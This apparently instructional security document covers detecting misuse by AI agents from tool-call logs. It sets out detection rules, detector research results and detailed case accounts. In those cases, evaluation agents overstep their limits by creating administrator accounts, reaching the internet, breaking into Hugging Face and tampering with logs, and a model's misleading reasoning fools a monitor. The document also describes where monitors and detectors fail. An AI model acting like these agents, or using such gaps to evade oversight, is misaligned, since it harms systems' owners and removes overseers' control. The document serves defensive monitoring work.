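| 7, new email address | 7 | 1 | 4 of 6 | Pivot, with an alert |

Once a session enters the scanning state, it stays there. If the rule rechecked the 80% condition after every call, the session would return to the start state when the agent posted a few comments, and a later account change would raise no alert.

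These thresholds suit a seven-call example but are far too low for real use. A shopping assistant that compares three products, opens the account page and corrects an old email address would trigger the alert. To choose better thresholds, a team can collect past sessions with legitimate account changes and count the targets the agent requested before each change. If 99% of those sessions had fewer than 30 targets, a threshold of 30 would rarely trigger an alert on similar sessions. The seven-call example would then trigger no alert, but a real scanner would probably request hundreds of pages.

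### Sessions the rule misses

An agent can change an account without scanning first. Someone with a stolen login may already know which setting to change, or a hidden instruction may name the form, so the session stays in the start state. The team still needs its rule on writes from read-only identities, though that rule does not cover an agent that is allowed to change accounts.

The state machine also resets every session. If the support agent opens sixty records on Monday and changes the address in one of them in a new session on Tuesday, neither session raises an alert, because Monday's has no account change and Tuesday's has no scanning. The team could keep the counts for each agent identity for a week, but a busy support agent opens sixty records a week in normal work, and a web scanner would always be in the scanning state.

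A narrower fix is for the rule to store the list of account records an agent opens when it opens an unusually large number in one session. The rule then raises an alert if the same identity changes one of those accounts within a week, in any session. The log also needs an identifier for the whole task, so that the rule can follow work that one agent starts and another finishes.

### Baselines

The sequence rule uses the same thresholds for every agent. A baseline describes one agent's normal behaviour, and new calls are unusual if they depart from it.

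| Baseline | What it describes | Possible departure in the shop example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Which operations the agent uses, and how often | It has never used the email form before |
| Target | Which pages, hosts and recipients it contacts | It has never contacted admin.internal |
| Rate | How many calls and refusals it has in an hour | Refusals rise if it keeps trying internal names |
| Order | Which call usually follows which | An account change follows a refusal |

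Teams can detect a change of behaviour in several ways. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tests some of them for people, programs and devices. The simplest method flags any combination that never occurred during a learning period, such as a program contacting a new destination. For rates, the paper uses z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a value is from its average. If an agent averages 40 calls an hour with a standard deviation of 10, an hour with 90 calls has a z-score of 5. Another method combines hourly counts of events, distinct actions, refusals and destinations to find hours that differ from the rest. A model can also learn which events usually follow one another and raise an alert when a different event follows.

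The order of calls is easier to describe if there are only a few labels for them. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) labels each step as exploring, executing, verifying or planning, which turns a session into a string of letters. Reading something new is exploring, while changing a file or calling a service to alter data is executing. In the shop example, calls 1 to 4 would be exploring and call 5 executing. But posting a comment and changing an email address would normally both be executing, so a detector of account changes needs finer classes. The scheme also labels a step as verifying if the agent retries the same tool right after an error. Call 7 changes the account using the same web tool as the refused call 6, so it would be labelled as verifying if the rule were applied literally.

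If misuse occurs while a detector is learning its baseline of normal behaviour, the misuse becomes part of that baseline. A very short session may also end before the detector has learned enough to score it. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) tested a baseline that learns from the current session and gives no score before the 20th event, so it would never score the seven-call log.

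Shavit's other baseline learned from earlier sessions by the same user. Both baselines used the frequency of each tool, the variety of its arguments and the timing of calls. Shavit tested them on simulated sessions of about 51 calls. In some sessions, a hidden instruction had caused a few of the calls. A few bad calls barely change the averages of a long session, and at a false positive rate of 5%, the behavioural detectors caught only 7% to 12% of these hijackings. Flagging sessions at random would have caught 5%.

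Another check caught 76% by comparing calls with the user's request instead of with past behaviour. Before the agent reads anything, a language model lists the tools the task should need and any argument values the request specifies, such as a named recipient. Ordinary code then checks each call against that plan. A hidden instruction that the agent reads later cannot expand the plan, because the model has already written it.

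The plan often leaves out something the agent legitimately needs. In a test on 76 tasks, the strictest version flagged 40% of the harmless ones. A looser version that ignored the order of calls and let the agent look up the user's own data freely still flagged about 28%, though it blocked only 8.8%. The method may also work less well for a scanner, since a request to look for weaknesses in a shop could justify submitting almost any form.

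### Two commercial systems

Datadog's rules for MCP servers show how a team might use baselines in a SIEM. In *MCP security risks*, Mooney describes a rule that raises an alert when the number of tool calls to a server departs from its usual level. A team can narrow this rule to one high-risk tool. Another rule learns what a tool's queries normally look like and flags those with unusual content, which is practical if the queries follow a fixed pattern. A third detects a surge of calls followed by unusual queries, which is stronger evidence than either alone. This is a short sequence rule, but it detects probing rather than account changes.

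Mooney also recommends watching for spikes in refused or failed calls by searching for status codes 401 and 500. That search would miss call 6, which returned 403, so a team should add 403 to it. To reduce noise, Mooney suggests suppression lists, which could, for example, ignore servers in test environments. A team that uses AI scanners should be careful with that advice, because many scanners work in test environments.

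Google's Agent Anomaly Detection went into private preview in September 2026. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, it works in layers to limit the cost. Lightweight statistical models check all the traffic and flag unusual sessions. A language model then evaluates those sessions and produces a verdict with an explanation, and a further analysis examines individual calls and their arguments. Detection runs separately from the agent, so it does not slow the agent down, but an account change may be complete before the system reports it.

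Pogorelec (2026), in *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*, gives the example of an inventory agent whose user asks to see 100 items at a time. The agent calls the same listing tool repeatedly, starting from a different item each time, until it has the whole catalogue. No call fails or breaks a rule, but the pattern is unusual. The sequence rule would find this only if the team counted each page of results as a separate target, because counting by tool would make the whole catalogue one target.

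The system is available only for agents that run on Google's platform, use its Python development kit and keep their logs, including prompts and responses, in the United States. Agents that don't meet these requirements are missing from the service's list of agents it can monitor, so the list may not include all of a team's agents. The overview gives no detection rate or false positive rate.

Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* also lists detectors for known patterns, such as commands that search for cloud credentials. These detectors need no baseline, so they work from an agent's first day. But changing an email address is an ordinary operation with no bad pattern to look for, so a team has to judge it by its context.

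### Metadata and content

Many teams record which tools an agent called but not the arguments or results. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) tested how much worse a detector performs without them.

Zavrak represented each session as a graph, with tool calls as points joined by links. Sequence links join consecutive calls, and data-flow links join a call to any later one whose arguments repeat text from its result. The check for repeated text covers only the first 50 characters and the first five words of a result, and skips results longer than 1,000 characters. The account page in call 4 would probably be too long, so no data-flow link would join reading the API key to posting it in call 5.

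The main data came from RAS-Eval, a benchmark of 80 tasks involving calendars, alarms, files, databases and web searches. The 605 benign sessions came from eight language models, while all 3,797 attacked sessions came from a single model, glm-4-flash. The attack altered both tool inputs and outputs in about 82% of the attacked sessions, only outputs in 11%, and only inputs in 7%.

Some detectors received only metadata: the tool's name, a number computed from its arguments and the length of the result. Others received the content of the arguments and results, encoded as lists of numbers that represent their meaning. Zavrak trained the detectors on 70% of the tasks, used 10% to decide when to stop training, and tested them on the remaining 20%.

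Zavrak's main measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attacked session a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC summarises performance across all alert thresholds, so it does not measure how many false alarms a team would get at the threshold it chose.

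| Detector | Information | Test tasks | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE | Metadata | Unseen | 0.640 |
| GAT | Metadata | Random split | 0.898 |
| GAT | Content | Unseen | 0.891 |
| GAT | Content | Random split | 0.992 |
| Simple neural network, no links | Content | Unseen | 0.896 |
| GraphSAGE | Content | Unseen | 0.917 |
| XGBoost | Content | Unseen | 0.975 |

GraphSAGE and GAT are neural networks that combine information about each call with information about the calls linked to it. XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees, did better without using those links. It flagged 92.7% of attacked sessions and 7.1% of benign ones.

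XGBoost, the best detector in the study, received only the average and maximum of each number across a session's calls. Rearranging the calls would not change its score, so it cannot detect a pivot as a change over time.

Random splits can overstate how well a detector finds attacks, because sessions from the same task appear in both the training and the test data. The detector can learn to recognise a task from its tools and arguments, then rely on what it learned about that task instead of on signs of an attack. With metadata, GAT scored 0.640 on unseen tasks and 0.898 on the random split. Scores with content rose less because they were already high.

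Recall, the share of attacked sessions that a detector flags, also depended on what the attack altered. In one run of GraphSAGE with content, recall was 0.869 when the attack altered both inputs and outputs, 0.818 when it altered only outputs, and 0.368 when it altered only inputs. The inputs-only figure is rough, since it comes from only 57 sessions. But it is worrying for account changes, because a harmful change of email address may differ from a legitimate one only in the address.

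On ATBench, a second benchmark with short sessions and more than 2,000 tools, the detectors scored between 0.73 and 0.78.

The high content scores may be partly due to the choice of models. All the attacked sessions came from glm-4-flash, while the benign ones came from eight models, so a detector could score well by recognising glm-4-flash's writing style. Zavrak found that metadata could not identify the model, but did not run the same check on content, where the style would show. A test on glm-4-flash sessions alone would separate signs of an attack from signs of the model, but too few of those sessions were benign.

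The detector also judges a session only after it ends, which is too late to prevent an account change. The study does not directly test whether a detector can find the point where an agent stops scanning and starts changing accounts, because most of the attacks alter tool inputs and outputs. The detectors may have recognised the tampered text itself. Still, the gap between metadata and content is large enough to suggest that a team should record arguments and results before putting much effort into a more complex model.

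### Learning the order of a fixed workflow

The order of tool calls is more useful when an agent follows the same steps every time. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) learns those steps from records of normal runs. It needs only the tool calls, their results and their order, which a gateway between the agent and its tools can record.

TraceAegis sorts tools into levels by the order in which they appear in normal runs. Tools that appear in either order share a level. It then divides each run into short units, and a language model summarises the conditions under which each unit occurs. In a clinic, for example, the agent looks up a patient's symptoms before it recommends a department, and it recommends orthopaedics for knee pain. TraceAegis flags a new run if it contains an unfamiliar unit, or if a familiar unit occurs under the wrong conditions, such as when the agent sends a patient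 with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department.

The researchers built one test around a clinic and another around company purchasing, each with 1,300 benign and 300 abnormal runs. Half of the abnormal runs made tool calls in an unfamiliar order, and the rest had a familiar order but content that did not fit. F1, which combines precision and recall, ranged from 0.74 to 0.97 depending on the language model TraceAegis used, and four of the five models scored about 0.90 or higher in both tests. With DeepSeek-V3 in the clinic test, precision was 0.967 and recall 0.963. When the same model judged the runs without TraceAegis, precision was 0.940 but recall was only 0.777.

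The levels mattered most. With another model, GPT-OSS-120B, F1 fell from 0.948 to 0.499 without the levels and to 0.892 without the conditions.

TraceAegis was also tested on a production agent that looks for software vulnerabilities at a technology company. An internal team attacked the agent and created 140 runs with abnormal paths, of which TraceAegis detected 132. In one run, the agent wrote its report before the verification step that should have come first. This test is closer to real use than any of the benchmarks. But the 94.3% that the paper reports as accuracy is recall, and the paper does not report how many normal runs TraceAegis flagged by mistake.

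When an agent normally makes its tool calls in a fixed order, a departure from that order can reveal a suspicious account change. If a support agent always verifies a customer's identity before changing an email address, a run that skips the verification stands out, even if the agent did no scanning. Checking the order suits web scanners much less, because a scanner chooses its next page based on what it has just found, so many harmless sessions will contain a sequence of calls that has not occurred before.

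### Finding the step where a run went wrong

After an alert, an analyst wants to know which call to look at first. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to detect abnormal runs and identify the first wrong step in each. The model can check a run at fixed intervals while the agent is still working. If it finds an error, the agent can go back to the step before the error and try again.

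The researchers made their data by taking a correct run, changing one step and having a language model continue from there. This gave them 63,484 runs, half normal and half anomalous, and they knew exactly where each error was. The errors were failures of reasoning or execution, wasted steps, and continuing when the task was finished or impossible. None of them were attacks, and although continuing in this way somewhat resembles overreach, the study did not test whether agents changed accounts they should have left alone.

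On new runs of the same kinds of task, TrajAD had a precision of 82.9% and a recall of 82.5%. In 53.75% of cases, it correctly gave the number of the step containing the error and described the error. The same model without the special training did both in 5.54% of cases.

For a harder test, the researchers trained a new version without any of the tasks that involve acting in a physical or simulated environment, then tested it on those tasks. Its F1 score for detecting anomalies was 83.1%, close to the 83.8% of the version that had trained on them. The score for finding the step fell more, from 52.5% to 38.3%. An analyst could start from the suggested step but would still have to read the calls around it.

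Returning an agent to an earlier step can save it from repeating an entire task, but it cannot undo the exposure of an API key that people have already read in a public comment. Checking at intervals can also detect harm too late. If the shop's log were checked after every five calls, the key would already be public at the first check, after call 5, and the email address would have changed before the second.

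### The 66.7% false positive rate

Zavrak mentions an earlier study of attack patterns over time that had a false positive rate of 66.7% on benign data. That figure is correct, but the test was small. Del Rosario (2026), in *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, asked a language model to classify 30 records of agents' work, and the model called 10 of the 15 benign records malicious. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 85%.

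The detector was a language model with 8 billion parameters that Del Rosario had trained further on security material. Zavrak's comparison table wrongly lists it as XGBoost or a random forest, which are both based on decision trees. The result is therefore little evidence about the kind of detector that did best in Zavrak's own tests.

In some ways the model did worse than the figure shows, because it could also answer "suspicious" and did so for the other five benign records. It labelled nine of the malicious records "malicious" and six "suspicious". A team that treated "suspicious" as an alert would have received alerts for all 30 records.

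When a benign workflow queried a database, turned the result into a PDF and emailed it, the model took this for data theft. It also flagged routine system monitoring and software releases as malicious. Del Rosario argues that the model learned to associate any series of steps with an attack because an estimated 90% of its training data was about attacks. Telling the model that most company workflows are benign, and giving it examples, did not change the overall results. The model had answered 74% of a set of multiple-choice security questions correctly, but knowing about attacks did not make it good at recognising ordinary work.

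### New tools and production logs

An agent's tools change often, and a detector may perform poorly on tools that were not in its training data. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, hid more and more of the familiar tool names in their test data. When fewer than about half of the calls used familiar tools, the ranking of the detectors reversed, and some that had looked best became the worst choice. These detectors had a special input for unknown tools, but it had never been used in training. Hiding some tool names during training is a simple precaution that largely fixed the problem.

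Detectors generalised less well to a new benchmark. Those trained on AgentDrift scored between 0.47 and 0.52 on AgentDojo, which is no better than guessing. One type of detector scored 0.996 when the researchers trained and tested it within AgentDojo, so that benchmark did contain detectable signs of an attack. But some of those signs were specific to the benchmark, such as fixed phrases in the attacks.

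AlignmentCheck, which was not trained on either benchmark, scored 0.930 on AgentDojo. It uses a language model to compare each new step with the original request and the earlier steps, and flags any step that seems to serve a different aim. Shavit's plan check makes a similar comparison, and it too did much better than detectors based on past behaviour. Both results suggest that a detector should be given the user's request, especially if it will be used on many different agents. It is a separate problem how many of its alerts would be genuine when attacks are rare.

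Abbasi and colleagues also reviewed eleven evaluations of such detectors, including those of TraceAegis and TrajAD. Six had no test on data from a second benchmark or source, and only one covered attackers who adapt to the detector.

Production logs are even scarcer. Of these studies, the red-team exercise with TraceAegis comes closest to using them, though its attacks were staged. Shavit tried a current agent in a live pilot, but no attack succeeded even without a defence, so the security results come from replaying an older agent's logs.

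A team can run a detector over its own sessions from last month to see how often it flags ordinary work. Google is developing a way for customers to test their own detection rules on past traffic like this. To find out what the detector misses, the team also needs sessions that contain a pivot. It can stage these with test accounts, including some in which the agent goes straight to the account change and some in which it waits until the next session.

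## What monitoring caught in the July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face intrusion

Staged attacks test a detector but not what people do with its alerts. The fullest public record of how people handle alerts is OpenAI's August 2026 report on its agents' intrusion at Hugging Face. It gives times, often to the minute, for the agents' actions and the staff's responses.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. Instead of solving the tasks, many looked for the answers and inferred that Hugging Face might host them. This was overreach by the agents, because no outside attacker directed them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on six days in all that Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent at OpenAI studying the agents on behalf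 of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In a summary of that work, Greenblatt (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July, and that 700 joined the attack.

### Times, alerts and decisions

| Time (UTC) | What agents did | Alert or response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May, 19:50 | Sent download requests to two Hugging Face datasets | An internal team noticed disallowed internet access around this time |
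| 26 May, 20:04 | Made their first confirmed write to an outside platform | None reported |
| 26 May, 20:15 | Asked to create a private dataset on Hugging Face | None reported |
| 26 June, 20:15 | Obtained an administrator token for Artifactory | None reported |
| 26 June, 20:28 and 20:37 | Created two administrator accounts there | None reported |
| 27 June | Swept the research network for open ports | Alert; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
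| 4 July, late | Overloaded Artifactory until it became unavailable | Alert on 5 July |
| 5 July, 19:50 | | Responders opened a security incident |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Reached the internet from the rebuilt system | None reported |
| 11 to 13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion |
| 19 July, 12:03 | Made unusual identity-related API calls | Alert |
| 19 July, 16:48 | Created another administrator account | |
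| 19 July, 17:37 | | Responders began stopping the runs |
| 20 July | | Responders removed 22 administrator accounts |

On 26 May the agents went from requesting a file to writing on an outside platform in 14 minutes, but they didn't change any accounts. This activity came from an unrelated research workload, and OpenAI has no evidence that it was connected to the July intrusion.

In June, the first new account appeared 13 minutes after the administrator token. Responders investigating the next day's port-sweep alert saw that agents were using Artifactory, the shared package store, to post messages to each other and to reach other systems. The on-call staff still let the run continue. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for detection and response did not recognize the significance of the agents' messages at the time.

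An outage exposed the unauthorised access. Agents used Artifactory so heavily that it failed late on 4 July, and responders who investigated the next day found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had taken administrator control. The agents had created the first such account almost nine days earlier. If they had put less load on the system, the account might have lasted longer.

Responders took Artifactory offline, kept its storage as evidence and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version went online early on 6 July, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet about 47 hours after the rebuild.

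OpenAI reports no alert of its own during the Hugging Face intrusion. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The alert on 19 July was about agents that had begun attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, and those attacks played no part in the Hugging Face compromise. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials, and the companies realised they might be investigating the same incident.

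The response on 19 July was much faster than in June, but stopping the runs still took more than five and a half hours from the alert. In that time, agents read 956 secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool. A team should therefore keep a copy of its logs and alerts somewhere the monitored systems cannot reach.

All three alerts, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, came on a weekend.

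### Whether scanning gave early warning

Teams watch for scanning because they expect an agent to explore before it changes anything, so an alert on the exploration should leave time to prevent the change. OpenAI doesn't give the hour of the June alert, but it came at least three and a half hours, and possibly more than a day, after agents had created the first administrator account.

The agents had explored earlier, though. On 12 June, two weeks before the new accounts, they used server-side request forgery to reach an internal service through Artifactory. Early on 26 June they were sharing what they had learned about the technique. OpenAI reports no alert about either activity. The monitoring tool detected port sweeps, a conspicuous kind of scanning that the agents began late in this case.

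Agents also went back to exploring each time they gained access. On 13 July they obtained new administrator credentials for Artifactory at 08:46, and by 09:16 they were using them to list its users, groups and permissions. New access gives an agent more to explore, so scanning and account changes can alternate. The three-state sequence rule moves from scanning to pivot only once, so it describes only one round of this alternation.

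A scan alert is therefore also a reason to check earlier activity. On 27 June the responders already knew that Artifactory was involved. A search for accounts created there in the previous two days should have found both administrator accounts, eight days before the outage led anyone to look.

The same alert came ten days before the agents reached the internet in July and two weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion. Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented either, because the July agents used a separate weakness in the rebuilt system. But it would have given staff time to find out what the agents had been doing. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

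On 19 July the alert did come before an account change, by 4 hours and 45 minutes. It flagged calls related to identities and roles, which are more closely related to accounts than port sweeps are. But this is weak evidence for preferring identity alerts, because responders removed 22 administrator accounts the next day and OpenAI's timeline gives a creation time for only one account from that period. Most of the others may have existed before the alert.

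### Which signals would have applied

The table matches some of these events to the signals covered so far. This matching is hindsight, since it starts from events already known to be harmful.

| Event | Signal | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May, write to Hugging Face | Write from an identity that should only read | Alert, if the team had declared the agents' web access read-only |
| 12 June, request to an internal service | Internal host | Alert, if Artifactory's own outgoing requests were in the log |
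| 26 June, new administrator accounts | Write from an identity that should only read | Missed, if the rule covered only the shared reader credential |
| 26 June, new administrator accounts | Scanning, then an account change in the same session | Probably missed |
| 12 July, private data copied to a public dataset | Sensitive read, then an outbound write | Alert on order; matching content would probably fail |
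| 19 July, identity-related calls | Departure from a baseline | An alert did fire |

The write on 26 May is the clearest case. OpenAI dates it from the log of its web cache, the service through which some agents could read the internet, so the log contained the record a detection rule would have needed.

The June accounts would have been harder to detect because the agents already held an administrator token when they created them. The log would have shown one administrator creating another, so a rule tied to the shared reader credential would not have matched. The team would have needed a rule about the action itself, such as an urgent alert whenever anyone outside a short list of staff creates an administrator on the package store.

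The sequence rule would have worked poorly because the work was spread over many agents. According to OpenAI, one agent obtained the token and another used it to create an account, so the scanning and the change may not have appeared in the same session. Counting by identity would not have helped either, because many workloads shared one credential. In emergency guidance after the attack, the Cloud Security Alliance advises security teams to correlate activity across agents, identities and systems instead of assessing alerts one at a time.

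On 12 July, agents encrypted a private benchmark archive, split it into parts and put the parts in a public dataset. Reading the archive and then writing to the public dataset would still have looked suspicious, but only to someone who could link the two actions, and the affected service's logs contain no session identifier from the agent's software.

Elastic also compared the stages of the attack with its own detection rules, and reports that existing rules cover those types of behaviour. This can help a team decide which rules to turn on, but it does not show that the rules would have led anyone to act in time, and a lack of signals was not the problem at Hugging Face.

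### How Hugging Face noticed and reconstructed the attack

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI with the detection. A language model separates real signals from everyday noise in the company's security records, and correlating several of those signals exposed the intrusion.

A longer technical timeline, released on 27 July, is less favourable. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several of the company's security tools, including its SIEM, had produced signals, but their priority stayed too low and nothing correlated them while the attack was running. Both accounts can be true if the correlation worked but came late.

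The dates fit that reading. Agents first extracted data from one of Hugging Face's production machines at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July. Their last recorded action was about 58 hours later, at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access. On Thursday, Hugging Face wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". It has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

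*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company on how it reconstructed the events. Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions and grouped them into some 6,280 clusters. They started with the agents' own logs. The agents had worked from a machine they had taken over outside both companies, and Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from it while stopping the intrusion. Investigators then matched the logged actions to entries in the platform's records. Few victims will be able to obtain an intruder's logs, so this reconstruction is probably more complete than most.

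According to noze, 7,677 of the actions, or 44%, took place on the Saturday. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed. A detector that counts refused calls should do well on such an attack, but the failures also make it harder to find the calls that matter. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* (skybrian) quotes the company describing the successful path as hidden among thousands of failed ones.

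Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the timeline, told Fortune that every destructive call the agent made to the cloud provider was a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out. A dry run changes nothing, so it counts as scanning, but a rule that checks only the operation's name would class it as a deletion. The agents did change other things, and they also opened a draft change to a private code repository, which nobody merged.

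Hugging Face used language models for the reconstruction too, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs inside the company. Hugging Face advises other teams to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need one.

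A plain text search of the logs found only a quarter of the exposed secrets, according to noze, because the agents had encoded the rest. Investigators had to work out the encoding to learn which credentials to replace. SANS, a security training organisation, reports that during recovery Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because it could not tell leftover benchmark code from real malware.

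### Automatic review, tested after the fact

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has an option called auto-review. When the agent proposes a tool call that needs elevated permissions, another model checks it first, then either asks the user to confirm the call or blocks it. The agents in the incident ran without auto-review. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI later applied the reviewer to some of their runs and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one.

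This is encouraging, because even one flag early in a run could have stopped it. But OpenAI doesn't give the number of runs or the share of harmless actions that the reviewer would also have flagged. That share matters a lot in a hacking exercise, where agents are supposed to do things that look dangerous. The test also could not show what the agents would have done after being blocked.

Anthropic has published more detail about a similar control, the auto mode of its coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic replayed three incidents in which Claude models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models' instructions ruled out internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open.

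| Model | Actions auto mode would have denied | Behaviour after a block, in limited tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Often tried a similar action, which auto mode blocked again |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Generally stopped attacking the real target |
| Internal research model | 7% | Rarely continued the attack |

Anthropic suggests that the 7% may be so low because the run looked like an ordinary hacking exercise, which auto mode is instructed to allow. OpenAI's on-call staff seem to have made a similar judgement on 27 June. Because some suspicious behaviour is legitimate in an evaluation, both people and models can mistakenly allow actions that the evaluation does not cover. Anthropic does not use auto mode in cybersecurity evaluations because it would flag too much.

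OpenAI also says that its current monitor, which reads what models write while they reason, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The usefulness of that alert would still have depended on the response, as it did with the alert on 27 June.

Written reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested a monitor that reviews sessions after they end, and it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The model had kept writing that the internet it could see was a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. When the monitor was run without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. In the research model's session, the reasoning helped the monitor, which flagged the session only where the model had described the harm it was causing. A team that logs the reasoning could run the monitor both with and without it, and investigate any session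 flagged in either run.

All such reviews depend on an accurate log. Greenblatt reports that agents tried to tamper with logs so that the scoring software would accept their cheating. OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed changed the records its graders and monitors ultimately saw.

### The Anthropic incident reported in September 2026

A fourth Anthropic incident, which those replays did not cover, is closer to the pattern of scanning followed by changes to access. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was doing an exercise that required it to break into a prepared machine and find hidden text. It accidentally cut off its own access to the machine and then tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software prevented that.

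The model began exploring and found a machine belonging to an unrelated organisation. A file there contained a password, which the model used to gain administrator access. It collected more credentials, changed the system's settings to make access easier, and read one person's personal information. The session ended when the model used up its allowance of text.

SecurityWeek reports that the model changed account settings, while Anthropic says it changed the system's settings. Under the definitions used here, altering an account would be an account-changing action, while opening up a remote-login service, for example, would be only a write action. The effect could be just as serious, so a team should treat any change that makes a system easier to enter as urgently as a new administrator account.

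Nobody noticed this incident for about seven months. Anthropic's July search of roughly 141,000 session records missed it, and staff found it in August while gathering records for METR. The company then scanned about 481 million records, and a first pass picked out 9.2 million for a Claude model to review. The review found no further cases as serious. Anthropic had already acknowledged, in its July report on the earlier incidents, that monitoring the evaluation logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

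The sequence rule suits this case better than the OpenAI one because a single agent did everything in one session. An alert on repeated failed attempts to end a task would have been even simpler. The model tried to give up eight times, so this alert would have brought someone to the session without anyone having to judge whether the agent was attacking anything.

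## False alarms, delay and the choice between alerting and blocking

Before a team sets an alert for a sign such as eight failed attempts to end a task, it needs to know how often that sign appears in harmless sessions, which vastly outnumber misused ones. The failed attempts look like an obvious warning when someone already knows the session went wrong.

### Base rates and precision

Suppose a company's agents run 100,000 sessions a day and 10 of those sessions involve misuse. The company uses XGBoost, the best detector in Zavrak's tests, which had a recall of 0.927 and a false positive rate of 0.071.

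| Sessions | Number | Share flagged | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misused | 10 | 92.7% | About 9 |
| Harmless | 99,990 | 7.1% | About 7,099 |

Precision, the share of flagged sessions that are real misuse, is about 0.13%. An analyst would open roughly 770 sessions for each real case. At ten minutes a session, reviewing one day's alerts would take 148 people a full eight-hour shift.

The general formula needs only the recall, the false positive rate and the base rate, which is the share of all sessions that involve misuse:

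```
precision =            recall × base rate
            ---------------------------------------------------
            recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)
```

Attacked sessions outnumber benign ones by more than six to one in Zavrak's own data, so the same detector would have a precision of about 99% there. A benchmark with that mix can also give the worse detector a higher score. A random forest had a higher F1 than XGBoost (0.972 against 0.958), but its false positive rate was 0.191. In the company's 100,000 sessions, it would raise about 12,000 more false alarms a day than XGBoost and catch, on average, 0.4 more misused sessions.

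For half the alerts to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one harmless session in 10,800. Raising the alert threshold lowers both this rate and recall, but Zavrak's data can't show how far recall would fall, since each test included only around 120 harmless sessions. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, a team would need about 32,000 harmless sessions in a row without a false alarm. A company this size has that many by mid-morning, so its own traffic is a much better test of the false positive rate than any public benchmark.

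At least one company has reached such a low alert rate. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in five months, out of tens of millions of agent runs, and none at the highest level. That is at most about one run in 10,000, and many of the alerts came from staff deliberately testing the monitor. Its recall is harder to judge because, although it flagged every case that employees had reported separately, it may also have missed cases that employees didn't notice.

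### What combining signals gains and costs

A team can cut false alarms by waiting for two signals in the same session. Suppose each signal appears in 1% of 100,000 harmless sessions, or 1,000. If the signals are independent, both appear in 1% of those 1,000 sessions, or 10. If half the sessions that show one signal also show the other, both appear in 500.

| Alert when | False alarms if independent | False alarms with half overlapping |
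|---|---|---|
| One chosen signal appears | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Both appear | 10 | 500 |
| Either appears | 1,990 | 1,500 |

Two signals from an agent often appear together because the same kind of work produces both. A web scanner requests many targets and gets many refusals, so seeing both signals adds little to seeing one. An internal hostname and an API key in an outgoing message overlap less, so a session with both deserves more attention. To measure the overlap, a team can count how many of last month's harmless sessions showed each signal and how many showed both.

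Requiring both signals also misses more misuse. If each appears in 9 of the 10 misused sessions, both appear together in at least 8, but if each appears in only 6, they might appear together in as few as 2.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports error rates for this tradeoff in a real product. Auto mode has a fast check that blocks 8.5% of harmless tool calls and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower check then reconsiders only the calls that the fast one blocked. With both checks, false blocks fall to 0.4% and misses rise to 17%. The miss rates are rough because they come from 52 real actions. All these rates are per call. At a false block rate of 0.4%, an agent that made 200 checked calls would have a 55% chance of at least one false block if errors were independent.

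Another way to combine signals is to give each one points and raise an alert when a user's total is high. Splunk's *AWS Bedrock Claude High Risk Filesystem and Exec Tool Invocation* records a "risk event" worth 50 points when a model calls tools such as a shell or a file editor, but raises no alert by itself. That is the right choice for this rule because it rates any use of a shell together with file writing as "critical", which would include most coding sessions, and its query doesn't make the comparison with each user's past behaviour that its description mentions. A points system counts overlapping signals twice unless the team limits the points that one cause can add.

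### Alerts caused by coding agents

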